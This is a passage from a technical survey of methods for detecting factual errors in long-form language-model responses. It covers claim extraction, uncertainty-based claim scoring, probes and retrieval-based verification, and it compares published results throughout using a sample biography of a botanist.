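Omissions are hard to measure because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Amit and colleagues could measure them because each of their tasks has exactly one full answer, such as a list of every animal mentioned in a passage. For open questions, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a full list of expected facts infeasible and instead uses Recall@K, which credits a response for each supported fact up to a target number, $K$. This penalises a response for saying too little, but a biography with $K$ trivial facts would get full marks even if it left out that its subject had committed fraud.

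Contradictions between claims are another case. If the biography said that Molbech died in 1950 and led her expedition in 1951, each claim might look plausible enough to pass a separate check. A grader that compares the two can be sure that at least one date is wrong without knowing which, so a high response-level score would be justified without singling out either claim.

The order of true claims can also mislead. "She lost her post at the university. She led an expedition to Greenland" suggests that Molbech went exploring after her career collapsed. If the sentences were reversed, they might suggest that she lost the job because of the expedition. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automatic checkers can catch this. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television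 episodes into events, then write a new story that presented the events as happening in a shuffled order. The events stayed the same, but their apparent causes and effects changed. People who reviewed a sample agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of the stories at every level of difficulty.

The checkers had the original source text and had to score the accurate summaries above the shuffled ones. These are the results for three methods that all used GPT-4o-mini:

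| Method | AUROC, average | AUROC, least shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole text at once | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Check each claim separately (FActScore's method) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Check each claim and the order of events (DoveScore) | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Checking claims separately did no better than guessing, as expected when every claim is true. Judging the whole text did better, but a score of 0.64 is still poor, and a current model might do much better than GPT-4o-mini. The stories were machine-written and deliberately deceptive, so the results don't show how often ordinary responses mislead in this way.

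DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed, works from individual claims and did about as well as the whole-text judge. It lists the events in the text, checks each one against the source, and then compares their order in the text with their order in the source. This suggests that claim-by-claim checking fails partly because of how the checker divides the text. "Molbech lost her post before the expedition" is also a claim, but a checker that extracts only "Molbech lost her post" and "Molbech led an expedition" never scores it.

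## Dividing a response into claims that can be checked

A *claim extractor*, usually a language model with a long prompt, divides a response into claims. It has to turn the Molbech biography, for example, into something like the ten claims listed at the start, without omitting or adding anything.

### From text to claims

Most extractors go through roughly the same steps, although some combine several of them in one prompt.

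An ordinary program splits the response into sentences, which works well for prose but less well for lists. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of the bullet point "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a report of what a company has done, depending on the line that introduces the list. Extractors therefore usually receive some of the surrounding text with each sentence, and often the user's question too.

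The extractor then drops anything that is not factual, such as greetings, advice and opinions. A sentence that mixes fact and opinion should be rewritten to keep only the fact, so "Her delightful field guide covers 200 mosses" becomes "Her field guide covers 200 mosses". Some systems also drop factual claims that are not worth checking. Researchers have judged this *check-worthiness* by public interest, potential harm or relevance to a topic. Metropolitansky and Larson avoid this filter because they consider check-worthiness subjective. The filter is also risky in an error detector, because the detector will miss any errors in the dropped claims.

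Next, the extractor breaks the remaining text into single claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) treats a claim as a description of one event or state, including any details, such as time or place, that help identify it.

Each claim must also make sense alone, because the checker may search for it without the rest of the response. "She" becomes "Grethe Molbech", and "the same university" becomes "the University of Copenhagen". Researchers call this rewriting *decontextualisation*. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that describes a man named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may find a building architect called Miller, and the checker would then accept the claim based on evidence about the wrong man.

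Finally, the system links each claim to the part of the response it came from, since the rewritten claim usually does not appear there word for word. An extractor that works one sentence at a time can record the source sentence. To make the link more precise, it can also copy the words the claim is based on, and a text search can confirm that they appear in the response. Without a link, the system may detect that the expedition date is wrong but be unable to find the words to highlight or change.

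### Good and bad splits

Suppose a longer biography contains this sentence:

> Molbech, who trained under Karen Friis, was the first woman to lead a Danish expedition to Greenland, and in 1962 she wrote a field guide to the mosses of Denmark.

A good split has four claims:

1. Grethe Molbech trained under Karen Friis.
2. Grethe Molbech was the first woman to lead a Danish expedition to Greenland.
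3. Grethe Molbech wrote a field guide to the mosses of Denmark.
4. Grethe Molbech wrote her field guide to the mosses of Denmark in 1962.

Claim 4 has to mention the guide again because "1962" on its own is not a claim. If Molbech never wrote a guide, claims 3 and 4 are both false, so one invention counts as two errors.

A poor split might lose the word "Danish" and produce "Grethe Molbech was the first woman to lead an expedition to Greenland". If a Norwegian woman had led one earlier, a checker would rightly reject this claim, and the system would flag a true sentence. If the split instead lost "the first woman", the claim "Grethe Molbech led a Danish expedition to Greenland" would pass even if another woman had led one before her, and the system would miss the error.

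An extractor might also take "she" to mean Friis and produce "Karen Friis wrote a field guide to the mosses of Denmark in 1962". A checker would probably find no support for that and raise a false alarm. The list would not include the claim that Molbech wrote the guide, so the checker would also miss a wrong year in the response.

### Sentences, claims, entities and spans

A system does not have to work with claims. It can also score whole sentences, *entities* (names, dates and numbers) or spans. These are the options for "She led an expedition to Greenland that set out in 1953":

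| Unit | Example | What it permits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The whole sentence | Flagging or deleting it, with no model needed to split the text | One wrong date casts doubt on everything else in the sentence |
| Claim | "Grethe Molbech's expedition to Greenland set out in 1953" | Searching for evidence and judging the claim true or false | A model has to write it and may distort it |
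| Entity | "1953" | Comparing it with a database entry, or replacing it | Misses errors in other words, such as "led" for "joined" |
| Span | "set out in 1953" | Highlighting or editing exact words | Needs the surrounding text to mean anything, and its boundaries are partly arbitrary |

Many systems use two of these, checking claims and then mapping the verdicts onto spans for display or editing.

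The choice of unit greatly affects the reported error rate. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash against Wikipedia, 72% of the claims were right but only 46% of the sentences, because a single wrong claim makes a sentence wrong. The claim figure also excludes subjective claims. Claims were easier to grade, too. Two language models agreed on 89–92% of claims and 82–85% of sentences, probably because a half-right sentence has no obvious grade. However, grading claims takes more work, since there were about five per sentence.

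Claims can also be too small for some purposes. One way of measuring a model's uncertainty turns claims into quiz questions, and Bouchard and colleagues found that many claims are too small to make good ones.

### From FActScore to Claimify

FActScore, a biography benchmark from 2023, popularized this approach. It splits a biography into *atomic facts*, each with a single piece of information, and reports the share that a source supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that FActScore's extraction method is specific to biographies. SAFE, a successor from 2024, handles other subjects. It adds steps to rewrite vague references and to remove claims irrelevant to the question.

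Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods assume every claim can be verified, which is unrealistic for most kinds of text. Their extractor, VeriScore, picks out only verifiable claims. It also uses the surrounding sentences during extraction, so it does not need SAFE's separate rewriting step.

Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify (2025) adds a test for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify rewrites the sentence to state it. Otherwise it extracts nothing from the sentence, even if parts of it are clear. It also puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a later step can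 treat those words as less reliable.

### Missed and invented claims

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four claim extractors on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, running all of them with GPT-4o. One extractor, DnD, splits sentences and restores context in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the response | Verifiable content covered | Unverifiable content left out |
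|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

DnD missed the smallest share of the verifiable content, but about 3,000 of its claims did not follow from the text. VeriScore extracted almost no unsupported claims but missed 44% of the verifiable content. Claimify best balanced coverage and accuracy, although its developers designed and ran the test and GPT-4o did the grading. The developers' manual checks agreed with 97% of a sample of the coverage labels, which gives some reassurance.

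Missing context was a problem for all four methods. Metropolitansky and Larson added as much context as possible to each claim, searched for evidence again and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's, with the other two methods in between. Some of these changes may only reflect differences between the two searches.

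Smaller reviews of other extractors found far fewer omissions. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. Only one misrepresented the response and 13 did not make sense alone, and the model had missed three other claims. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 text segments, mostly minor ones such as slight changes of meaning and incomplete splits, but no omissions. Differences in the texts and instructions probably explain part of the gap between these results and VeriScore's 44%. Nearly everything in a biography is a plain factual statement, whereas a chatbot's answer mixes facts with advice, and VeriScore's prompt instructs the model to be selective.

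A system cannot flag a claim that it never extracted. If errors are as likely to be missed as any other content, then

$$\text{share of errors caught} = \text{extraction recall} \times \text{checker recall}$$

where extraction recall is the share of verifiable content that the extractor covers. A checker that catches 80% of the wrong claims it receives would catch about 70% of all errors with Claimify's coverage and 45% with VeriScore's. Even a perfect checker could not get above 56% with VeriScore.

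These losses do not show up in the final score. If an extractor misses the false claim about 1953 in the short Molbech biography, the response scores 100% instead of 90%, because the other nine claims are true. A system should therefore record which sentences produced no claims, and should not count a sentence as passed if Claimify dropped it as ambiguous.

### How finely to split

Splitting a response into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson start from "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" and work down to "California exists". Trivial claims like this raise the score without making the response better. Adding "Molbech was a person" and "Greenland exists" to the ten Molbech claims would raise the share of correct claims from 90% to 92%.

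Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to score several models and found that it counted bare song titles as supported claims. It also counted "was a community leader" twice for the same person, the second time with a grammatical error. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims. They chose the sample to balance different verdicts, so 8% is not the overall rate of such errors.

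They also found true claims that had nothing to do with the question. For example, one model that had no information about a garden designer wrote about garden designers in general. For models that gave long answers, a filter meant to remove irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4–7 percentage points on biographies and 11–15 on more general questions. But the filter removed too many claims. Where the two researchers agreed on a label, only 55% of the removed claims were irrelevant. This kind of filter makes more sense for ranking models than for finding errors, since an irrelevant falsehood can still mislead a reader.

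Splitting a response into too few claims can hide errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker can approve a three-part claim because the evidence strongly supports two parts, even though it contradicts the third. Judging the parts separately exposes the contradiction, as long as one refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim. But the paper also reports evidence that splitting too finely adds noise.

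The number of claims is a poor guide to the quality of a split. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), VeriScore produced 8.33 claims on average, and the verdicts based on them had an F1 of 69.8%. A model trained to split text produced almost as many, 8.14, but its F1 was two points higher. Another method, DyDecomp, produced only 1.66 and seemed to favour "supported" verdicts. Small flaws in a split may have little effect on the overall score. When the VetScore researchers corrected the faulty splits by hand, the scores of those segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120 segments.

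### Kaleidoscope

A current system with a simpler design is Kaleidoscope, which Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*. It comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and helps teams test their chatbots rather than filter live answers. To score accuracy, it

1. splits the response into sentences with a standard program,
2. turns the sentences into "meaningful chunks",
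3. removes short fragments and stray citation marks with fixed rules,
4. has a language model decide, with the surrounding text in view, whether each remaining chunk is worth checking,
5. has a judge model mark each remaining claim as accurate or not against the chatbot's knowledge base or cited sources, and
6. marks the whole response as inaccurate if any claim lacks support.

Check-worthiness here mostly means leaving out headings and filler, which is safer than guessing what matters to the public. The chunks seem to stay closer to the original wording than Claimify's rewritten claims, which makes them easier to highlight. Human reviewers see the highlighted claims with suggested verdicts, but they have to choose a label themselves instead of approving the suggestion.

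The last step fails a response if even one claim is rejected. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of accurate claims, independently of each other, a fully accurate response with 25 claims would fail about 40% of the time. Kaleidoscope compares its judges with human labels and excludes any with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.5 or less. This threshold is low, because random guessing scores about 0.5 when two labels are equally common. Tan, Jaggi and colleagues left accuracy out of their published judge experiments because it is scored by this separate procedure, so there is no figure for how well the claim scoring works. They warn that claim scoring is expensive, since every claim needs its own model calls.

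### Repeated runs

Extractors can produce different lists of claims from the same response. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. This test is strict, since one different claim among 25 is enough to fail it, but a claim flagged in one run may still be missing from the next. A system that sends claims to several checks should extract them once and use the same list for every check.

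The verdicts vary as well. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared two ways of answering questions about a set of research papers. Cochran preregistered the main comparison but added the analysis of individual claims later. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted the claims, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited passages supported, partly supported, contradicted or did not support each claim that had citations. Rerunning the same requests changed 24 of 241 verdicts (10%) for one system and 19 of 132 (14%) for the other. The overall rates moved by at most four percentage points because many of the changes cancelled out. This variation is tolerable when comparing two systems, but much less so when deciding whether to delete a particular sentence.

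Cochran did not rerun the extraction, so these figures exclude any variation in the claims themselves. They also do not measure accuracy. On a sample of 100 claims, with verdicts reduced to "supported" or "not supported", the original verdicts matched one human annotator's on only 54 claims and the other's on only 50. The largest cause of disagreement was a programming error that cut off long passages before GPT-5.4 received them, and rerunning the same requests repeated the error.

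## Scoring claims from the model's own uncertainty

Searching for evidence on all 25 claims in a long biography takes time and money, so a system can first rank the claims by how unsure the model seems about each one. The ranking methods score each claim without outside evidence, using the same signals as response-level scores, such as agreement between answers and token probabilities.

### Support across repeated responses

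The simplest method, *claim–response entailment*, runs the same prompt several more times and measures how far the new responses support each claim in the original. If $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the new responses, and $p_e(y_j, s)$ is an entailment model's probability that response $y_j$ entails claim $s$, the confidence in the claim is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

Suppose a model writes ten more biographies of Molbech. Nine mention that she taught at the University of Copenhagen, three date the expedition to 1953, and one mentions fourteen new species. With a perfect entailment model, these claims would score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The claim about the species is true but scores lower than the wrong date, because a biography that omits a claim lowers its score as much as one that contradicts it.

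Other versions of the formula differ in how they score a response that doesn't mention the claim. *Non-contradiction* replaces $p_e$ with $1 - p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of a contradiction, and *contrasted entailment* uses $p_e/(p_e + p_c)$. If a biography doesn't mention new species, the entailment model might assign a probability of 0.02 to entailment, 0.02 to contradiction and 0.96 to neither. That biography contributes 0.02 under plain entailment, 0.98 under non-contradiction and 0.5 under contrasted entailment. Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment worked best in all ten of their test settings, so a model's failure to repeat a claim seems to be evidence against it.

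### Graph centrality

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, extended this method by also using the connections between claims. They split several responses into claims, merge the duplicates, and draw a graph with one node for each response and one for each claim. A line joins a response to every claim it entails. The number of lines at a claim, divided by the number of responses, is the entailment score again. Measures of *centrality*, which is how well connected a node is, can also take account of the rest of the graph. In a connected graph with $|V|$ nodes, the *closeness centrality* of claim $s$ is

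$$C(s) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{v} d(s, v)}$$

where $d(s,v)$ is the number of lines on the shortest path from $s$ to node $v$.

Suppose four biographies contain ten different claims between them, and one of the claims is in all four. The field guide appears only in biographies A and B, which between them contain eight of the other nine claims. The date 1953 appears only in C and D, which between them contain five of the other nine. Both claims have an entailment score of 0.5. Each is one step from the two biographies that contain it, three steps from the other two, two steps from any claim that shares a biography with it, and four steps from the remaining claims. The distances add up to 28 for the field guide and 34 for the date, so their closeness scores are 13/28 (0.46) and 13/34 (0.38). The date ranks lower because its two biographies contain fewer of the other claims.

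Jiang and colleagues found that closeness worked best of the centrality measures they tried, improving on earlier methods by an average of 6.8% in area under the precision–recall curve. *SeSE* (2025) scores claims on the same kind of graph with a measure of structural entropy and reports better results than with centrality.

### Questions made from claims

Another method turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times without the original response in view, and measures how well the answers agree. Semantic entropy works this way on long texts.

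Writing a suitable question can be hard. Bouchard and colleagues use the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. Even a model that has learned all five could give a different answer each time and appear uncertain. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of right answers, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. The full sentence, which lists all five professions, allows a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", because only the complete list answers it.

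Separate questions do have one advantage, which is that they free the model from the story it has already told, such as a life invented to fit a wrong profession. Fan and colleagues designed IUQ to exploit this. It generates up to three questions per claim and three answers to each. The model then estimates how far the answers contradict that claim and the claims before it. Contradictions lower the confidence in the claim and, by an amount that fades with distance, in the claims after it. IUQ combines this penalty with the claim–response score. (The formula in the paper multiplies the two, which would give a claim that no response supports the lowest possible uncertainty, so it is presumably a misprint.)

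IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864 on six models' biographies of 50 people, compared with 0.833 for claim–response entailment and 0.841 for closeness. On 50 more general topics, the figures were 0.740, 0.723 and 0.714, respectively. These gains are small for the extra computation. Scoring 9,035 claims from GPT-4o's responses required 61,161 short answers, and IUQ used about 47% more tokens than the graph method.

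### How well the scores separate claims

Bouchard and colleagues compared these families of methods, apart from IUQ, on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. One dataset had 500 prompts for biographies. The other had 400 prompts for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote an original response and ten more for every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims against Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method for each model:

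| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim–response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph centrality | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Model's stated confidence in each claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Questions made from claims | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best method for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The best claim-level AUROC for each model and dataset was between 0.67 and 0.80. Claim–response entailment was always the best method or within 0.01 of it, so the graph's extra complexity barely improved detection. Sentence-level AUROC never exceeded 0.716, and the question method was much more competitive there, as the Katherine Ryan example would suggest.

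These AUROCs appear to pool claims from all the responses in a dataset, so some of the separation may come from distinguishing well-known subjects from obscure ones. Scores are lower on the science and geography questions, which cover only subjects with long Wikipedia articles and so leave less room for this effect. The different subject matter could also explain the lower scores.

The scores are poor estimates of the probability that a claim is right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of claims that are right. It was 0.10–0.17 for claim–response entailment, so a claim scored 0.8 could easily have a 65% or 95% chance of being right. For some graph measures, such as PageRank, it was above 0.6. PageRank scores add up to 1 across the graph, so each claim's score is tiny however reliable the claim is.

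A developer therefore has to choose a threshold using labelled claims. Bouchard and colleagues concluded that a threshold chosen on one dataset works on the other with little loss, but their figures support this only weakly. For Llama 4's biographies, claim–response entailment had an F1 of 0.840 with a threshold chosen on the biographies and 0.812 with one chosen on the science and geography set. The second threshold was no better than having no filter, because 69% of the claims were right and accepting all of them would already give an F1 of about 0.81.

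The researchers also averaged the claim scores in each response and correlated the average with the share of claims that were right. The best method for each model had a correlation of 0.60–0.74 on biographies and 0.37–0.62 on science and geography. Using the minimum claim score instead of the mean lowered the correlation by 0.10–0.17 on average. A developer who wants to catch any possible error might still prefer the minimum, because the correlation only measures how well a score tracks the overall share of errors.

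### The cost of repeated responses

The methods differ more in cost than in accuracy. For a response with 25 claims in five sentences, ten extra responses, and one question per claim with six answers, Bouchard and colleagues' formulas give these totals:

| Method | Extra generations | Comparisons between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–response entailment | 10 | 50 |
| Claim–response entailment | 11 | 250 |
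| Graph centrality | 31 | about 750 |
| Questions made from claims | 176 | 125 |

A generation is one output from a language model. Claim–response entailment uses 11 generations, ten for the extra responses and one to extract the claims. The graph method also splits and merges the claims from every extra response. Most of the question method's 176 generations are short answers, so they take less computation than 176 biographies would. The 250 comparisons took roughly 20 seconds per response on a single NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor.

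Ten extra responses are probably more than a system needs. Going from one to three extra responses raised the AUROC of claim–response entailment by 0.05–0.07, but going beyond five typically added less than 0.01. Using five reduces the work to six generations and 125 comparisons, which still takes several times as much computation as writing the original response.

### Token probabilities

A model computes token probabilities as it generates a response, so using them to score claims requires no extra responses. But they reflect uncertainty about wording and what to say next, as well as about facts. After "She led an expedition to Greenland in", a model may split its probability between two years, or between a year and the purpose of the trip (as in "in search of"). Only the split between years suggests a factual error.

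Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, developed *claim-conditioned probability* (CCP) to isolate this last kind. CCP takes the most likely alternatives to each word, substitutes them one at a time, and uses an entailment model to compare each new text with the original. Let $E$ be the set of alternatives that keep the meaning, including the word itself, and $K$ the set that contradict it. For word $x_j$,

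$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{x \in E} P(x)}{\sum_{x \in E \cup K} P(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ is the model's probability for word $x$ at that position. Alternatives that neither keep nor contradict the meaning drop out. Suppose the model gives "1953" a probability of 0.4, "1951" 0.2 and "search" (as in "in search of mosses") 0.3. The raw probability of 1953 is 0.4, but its CCP is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, because "search" would begin a different claim. The uncertainty of a whole claim is one minus the product of the CCPs of its words, with function words such as "in" counting as 1.

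*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) tested CCP on 4,873 answers in English, French, Spanish and German from four small open models. A simple program split the answers into 20,751 "claims" at punctuation and common function words, in 0.2% of the time the models took to write them. It would split the Greenland sentence into pieces such as "to Greenland" and "in 1953", so these units are closer to spans than to self-contained claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled the claims using Wikipedia, and the benchmark keeps only answers on which the two models agreed about every claim. This filter makes the labels more reliable but removes many ambiguous cases.

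CCP had an AUROC of 0.772 but added 124% to the time the models took to write the answers. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.737 and added only 0.5%. CCP caught only 23.5% of the wrong claims at the threshold where 80% of its flags were correct. About 30% of the claims in the benchmark were wrong, so a smaller share of flags would be correct for a model that makes fewer errors.

The slow part of CCP is the entailment model. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, replaced it with a table of which tokens tend to appear next to each other on Wikipedia. In one of their examples, a model gives a wrong price of $1,699 after hesitating between "699" and "499". Those tokens contradict each other and occur beside similar neighbours, whereas "an" and "the" are merely different ways to continue. For candidate tokens $i$ and $j$, let $N_i$ and $N_j$ be their sets of $\nu$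 most frequent neighbours. Unless one token is the beginning of the other, the non-contradiction score is

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{\nu}$$

The scores form a weighted graph over the candidates. The method, KTC, combines this graph with the candidates' probabilities:

$$M \propto \Pi^{1/2} e^{-\tau L}\, \Pi^{1/2}$$

Here $L$ is the graph's Laplacian matrix, $\Pi$ is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities, and $\tau$ is a setting, usually 0.2 or 0.3. KTC scales the eigenvalues of $M$ to add up to 1 and uses their entropy as the token's uncertainty. With ten equally likely candidates and $\tau = 0.3$, the entropy is 2.30 if they all contradict each other and 1.30 if none do. If one candidate has all the probability, the entropy is zero.

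The researchers tested KTC on 698 human-labelled answers from MUCH and an earlier dataset called Mu-SHROOM. CCP had the best AUROC, but KTC added only 5.6% to the generation time on a CPU, while versions of CCP with a comparable AUROC added 46% on a GPU. KTC was also more precise at the top of the ranking, with an average precision of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for CCP, over the range of thresholds that catch up to a fifth of the errors. The researchers chose KTC's settings on these answers, but it was still more accurate for the time it added on the remaining 4,673 MUCH answers, without further tuning.

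Token methods may do worse on longer text than on the answers in MUCH, which average only about 25 tokens. In Fan and colleagues' tests, CCP's average AUROC was 0.651 on biographies and 0.533 on general topics, both far below the scores for claim–response entailment.

### Probes on tokens and entities

A probe can also score each token as the model writes it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect made-up names, dates, citations and other entities. For training labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity in a large set of long responses. They counted an entity as hallucinated if the search results contradicted it or contained too little information, so a probe may also learn to flag true but obscure details.

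Quite a few of the labels are wrong. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The basic probe gives token $i$ a probability of $\sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$, where $h_i$ is the list of the token's activations at a late layer, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. As training proceeds, the loss depends more on this maximum, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters can change what the model writes, but in experiments a penalty on such changes kept them small with little loss of accuracy.

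These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on LongFact prompts:

| Method | AUROC | Hallucinated entities caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Basic probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes did about as well on medical questions, which were not in the training data. On long text, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long responses. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports that replacing the basic probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.953 on Qwen2.5-7B. But the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. The paper also lists identical values for AUROC and accuracy, which suggests a mistake in one of them.

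A probe can also check text written by a different model if the system runs that text through the model the probe was trained on. Across five open models, this usually changed the AUROC by only 0.02–0.04. Developers could therefore use an open model to check responses from a commercial model whose activations they cannot access. It is unclear how well this would work for today's leading models, because Obeso and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters and found that detection was harder on text from larger models.

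The probes are less suited to errors in how entities relate to each other. If a biography says that Molbech trained under Karen Friis when Molbech actually taught Friis, both names are real, so the probes have no false entity to flag. The researchers themselves consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

### Choosing which claims to check

Bouchard and colleagues also tested dropping the claims with the lowest scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, dropping the lower-scoring half raised the share of right claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. These biographies had about 22 claims each, 16 right and 6 wrong. Dropping half would leave about 10 right claims and 1 wrong one, so it would remove about 5 errors and 6 true statements.

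These scores are better for ranking claims to check than for deciding which ones are false. For many uses, deleting six true statements to remove five errors is not worthwhile. Searching for evidence on those 11 claims instead would check about five of the six errors with half the searches.

The scores also don't supply the right answer. Disagreement about a date is a good reason to look it up, but the most common answer may be wrong.

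Errors that the model repeats every time are as much of a problem for claim-level scores as for response-level scores. Claim–response entailment ranks such claims last for checking, and graph centrality has the same weakness. Asking separate questions helps only if the model's answers vary, and CCP and KTC help only if the model assigns some probability to other answers. Probes have a better chance of catching these errors, as in the earlier tests on short answers, but Obeso and colleagues' results for long responses do not separate repeated errors from other errors.

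## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

An archive record that dates Molbech's expedition to 1951 can show that the model's date is wrong, even if the model repeats that date every time, and it also supplies the correct one. But relying on outside evidence can introduce new errors, because the search may miss the record or the model that compares the record with the claim may get the comparison wrong.

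### One claim, step by step

To check the claim "Grethe Molbech's expedition to Greenland set out in 1953", the system first writes a search query. It can use the claim itself, but if the date is wrong, the search may favour pages with the same mistake. A query without the date, such as "Grethe Molbech Greenland expedition departure", might work better.

The system then retrieves passages. *Keyword search* ranks them by the words they share with the query. *Dense search* converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how similar their lists are to the query's, so it can match "set out" with "sailed". *Hybrid search* merges the two rankings. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, merged them by giving each passage $d$ the score

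$$\sum_{L} \frac{1}{60 + r_L(d)}$$

where $r_L(d)$ is the passage's position in list $L$, counting from zero. A passage in tenth place on both lists scores $2/69$, or 0.029. That beats a passage that tops one list and is missing from the other, which scores $1/60$, or 0.017.

Next, the system selects the passages to pass on. Pavlíček and colleagues allowed up to eight passages, totaling at most 16,000 characters. Suppose one of them is a line from a university archive: "Molbech's party left Copenhagen for Greenland in June 1951."

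A *verifier*, usually a language model, compares the claim with the selected passages and returns a verdict, here "contradicted", and the passage that justifies it. Some systems then apply fixed rules to the verdict, such as rejecting "supported" if the verifier cites no supporting passage.

Some claims take several searches to check. To check whether Molbech trained under a Norwegian, the system has to find out who trained her and then where that person came from, and the second source may not mention Molbech.

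### Three verdicts

Most verifiers label a claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence". The third label leaves open whether the claim is true. For example, if the search finds nothing about how many moss species Molbech described, the claim that she described fourteen may still be true. The verifier's prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a hard rule that missing evidence doesn't count as contradiction, because without this rule the verifier labels claims that the evidence doesn't mention as "contradicted".

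A verifier can leave many claims undecided that human annotators consider supported. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) tested several verifiers on biographies with an average of 31 claims, using passages from Wikipedia. With Llama 3.1 70B, VeriScore's verifier marked 12 claims per biography as supported, none as contradicted and 18 as undecided. Human annotators had marked 20 as supported, so at least about eight of the undecided claims were ones they would have accepted. The verdicts also change with the source. On answers to history questions, one version of the paper's own checker left ten claims per answer undecided with Wikipedia and three with Google, while the number of contradicted claims stayed at one.

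When a source should mention a claimed fact but doesn't, the omission can count against the claim. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) accepts a negative answer only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. A full official list of everyone who led a Danish expedition to Greenland in the 1950s would contradict claim 6 if it left Molbech out, but a list of only famous leaders, or one that covered only the 1940s, would not. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses a looser rule and treats a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to support it. That rule is more reasonable for a supposed scientific consensus, which should be documented, than for the life of an obscure botanist.

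*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) warns that verifiers can also make the opposite mistake, returning "supported" when the evidence is related to a claim but incomplete. For example, a passage might discuss Molbech's new moss species without saying how many there are. It overlaps heavily with the claim about fourteen species, but it doesn't establish the number.

### Supplied documents and the wider world

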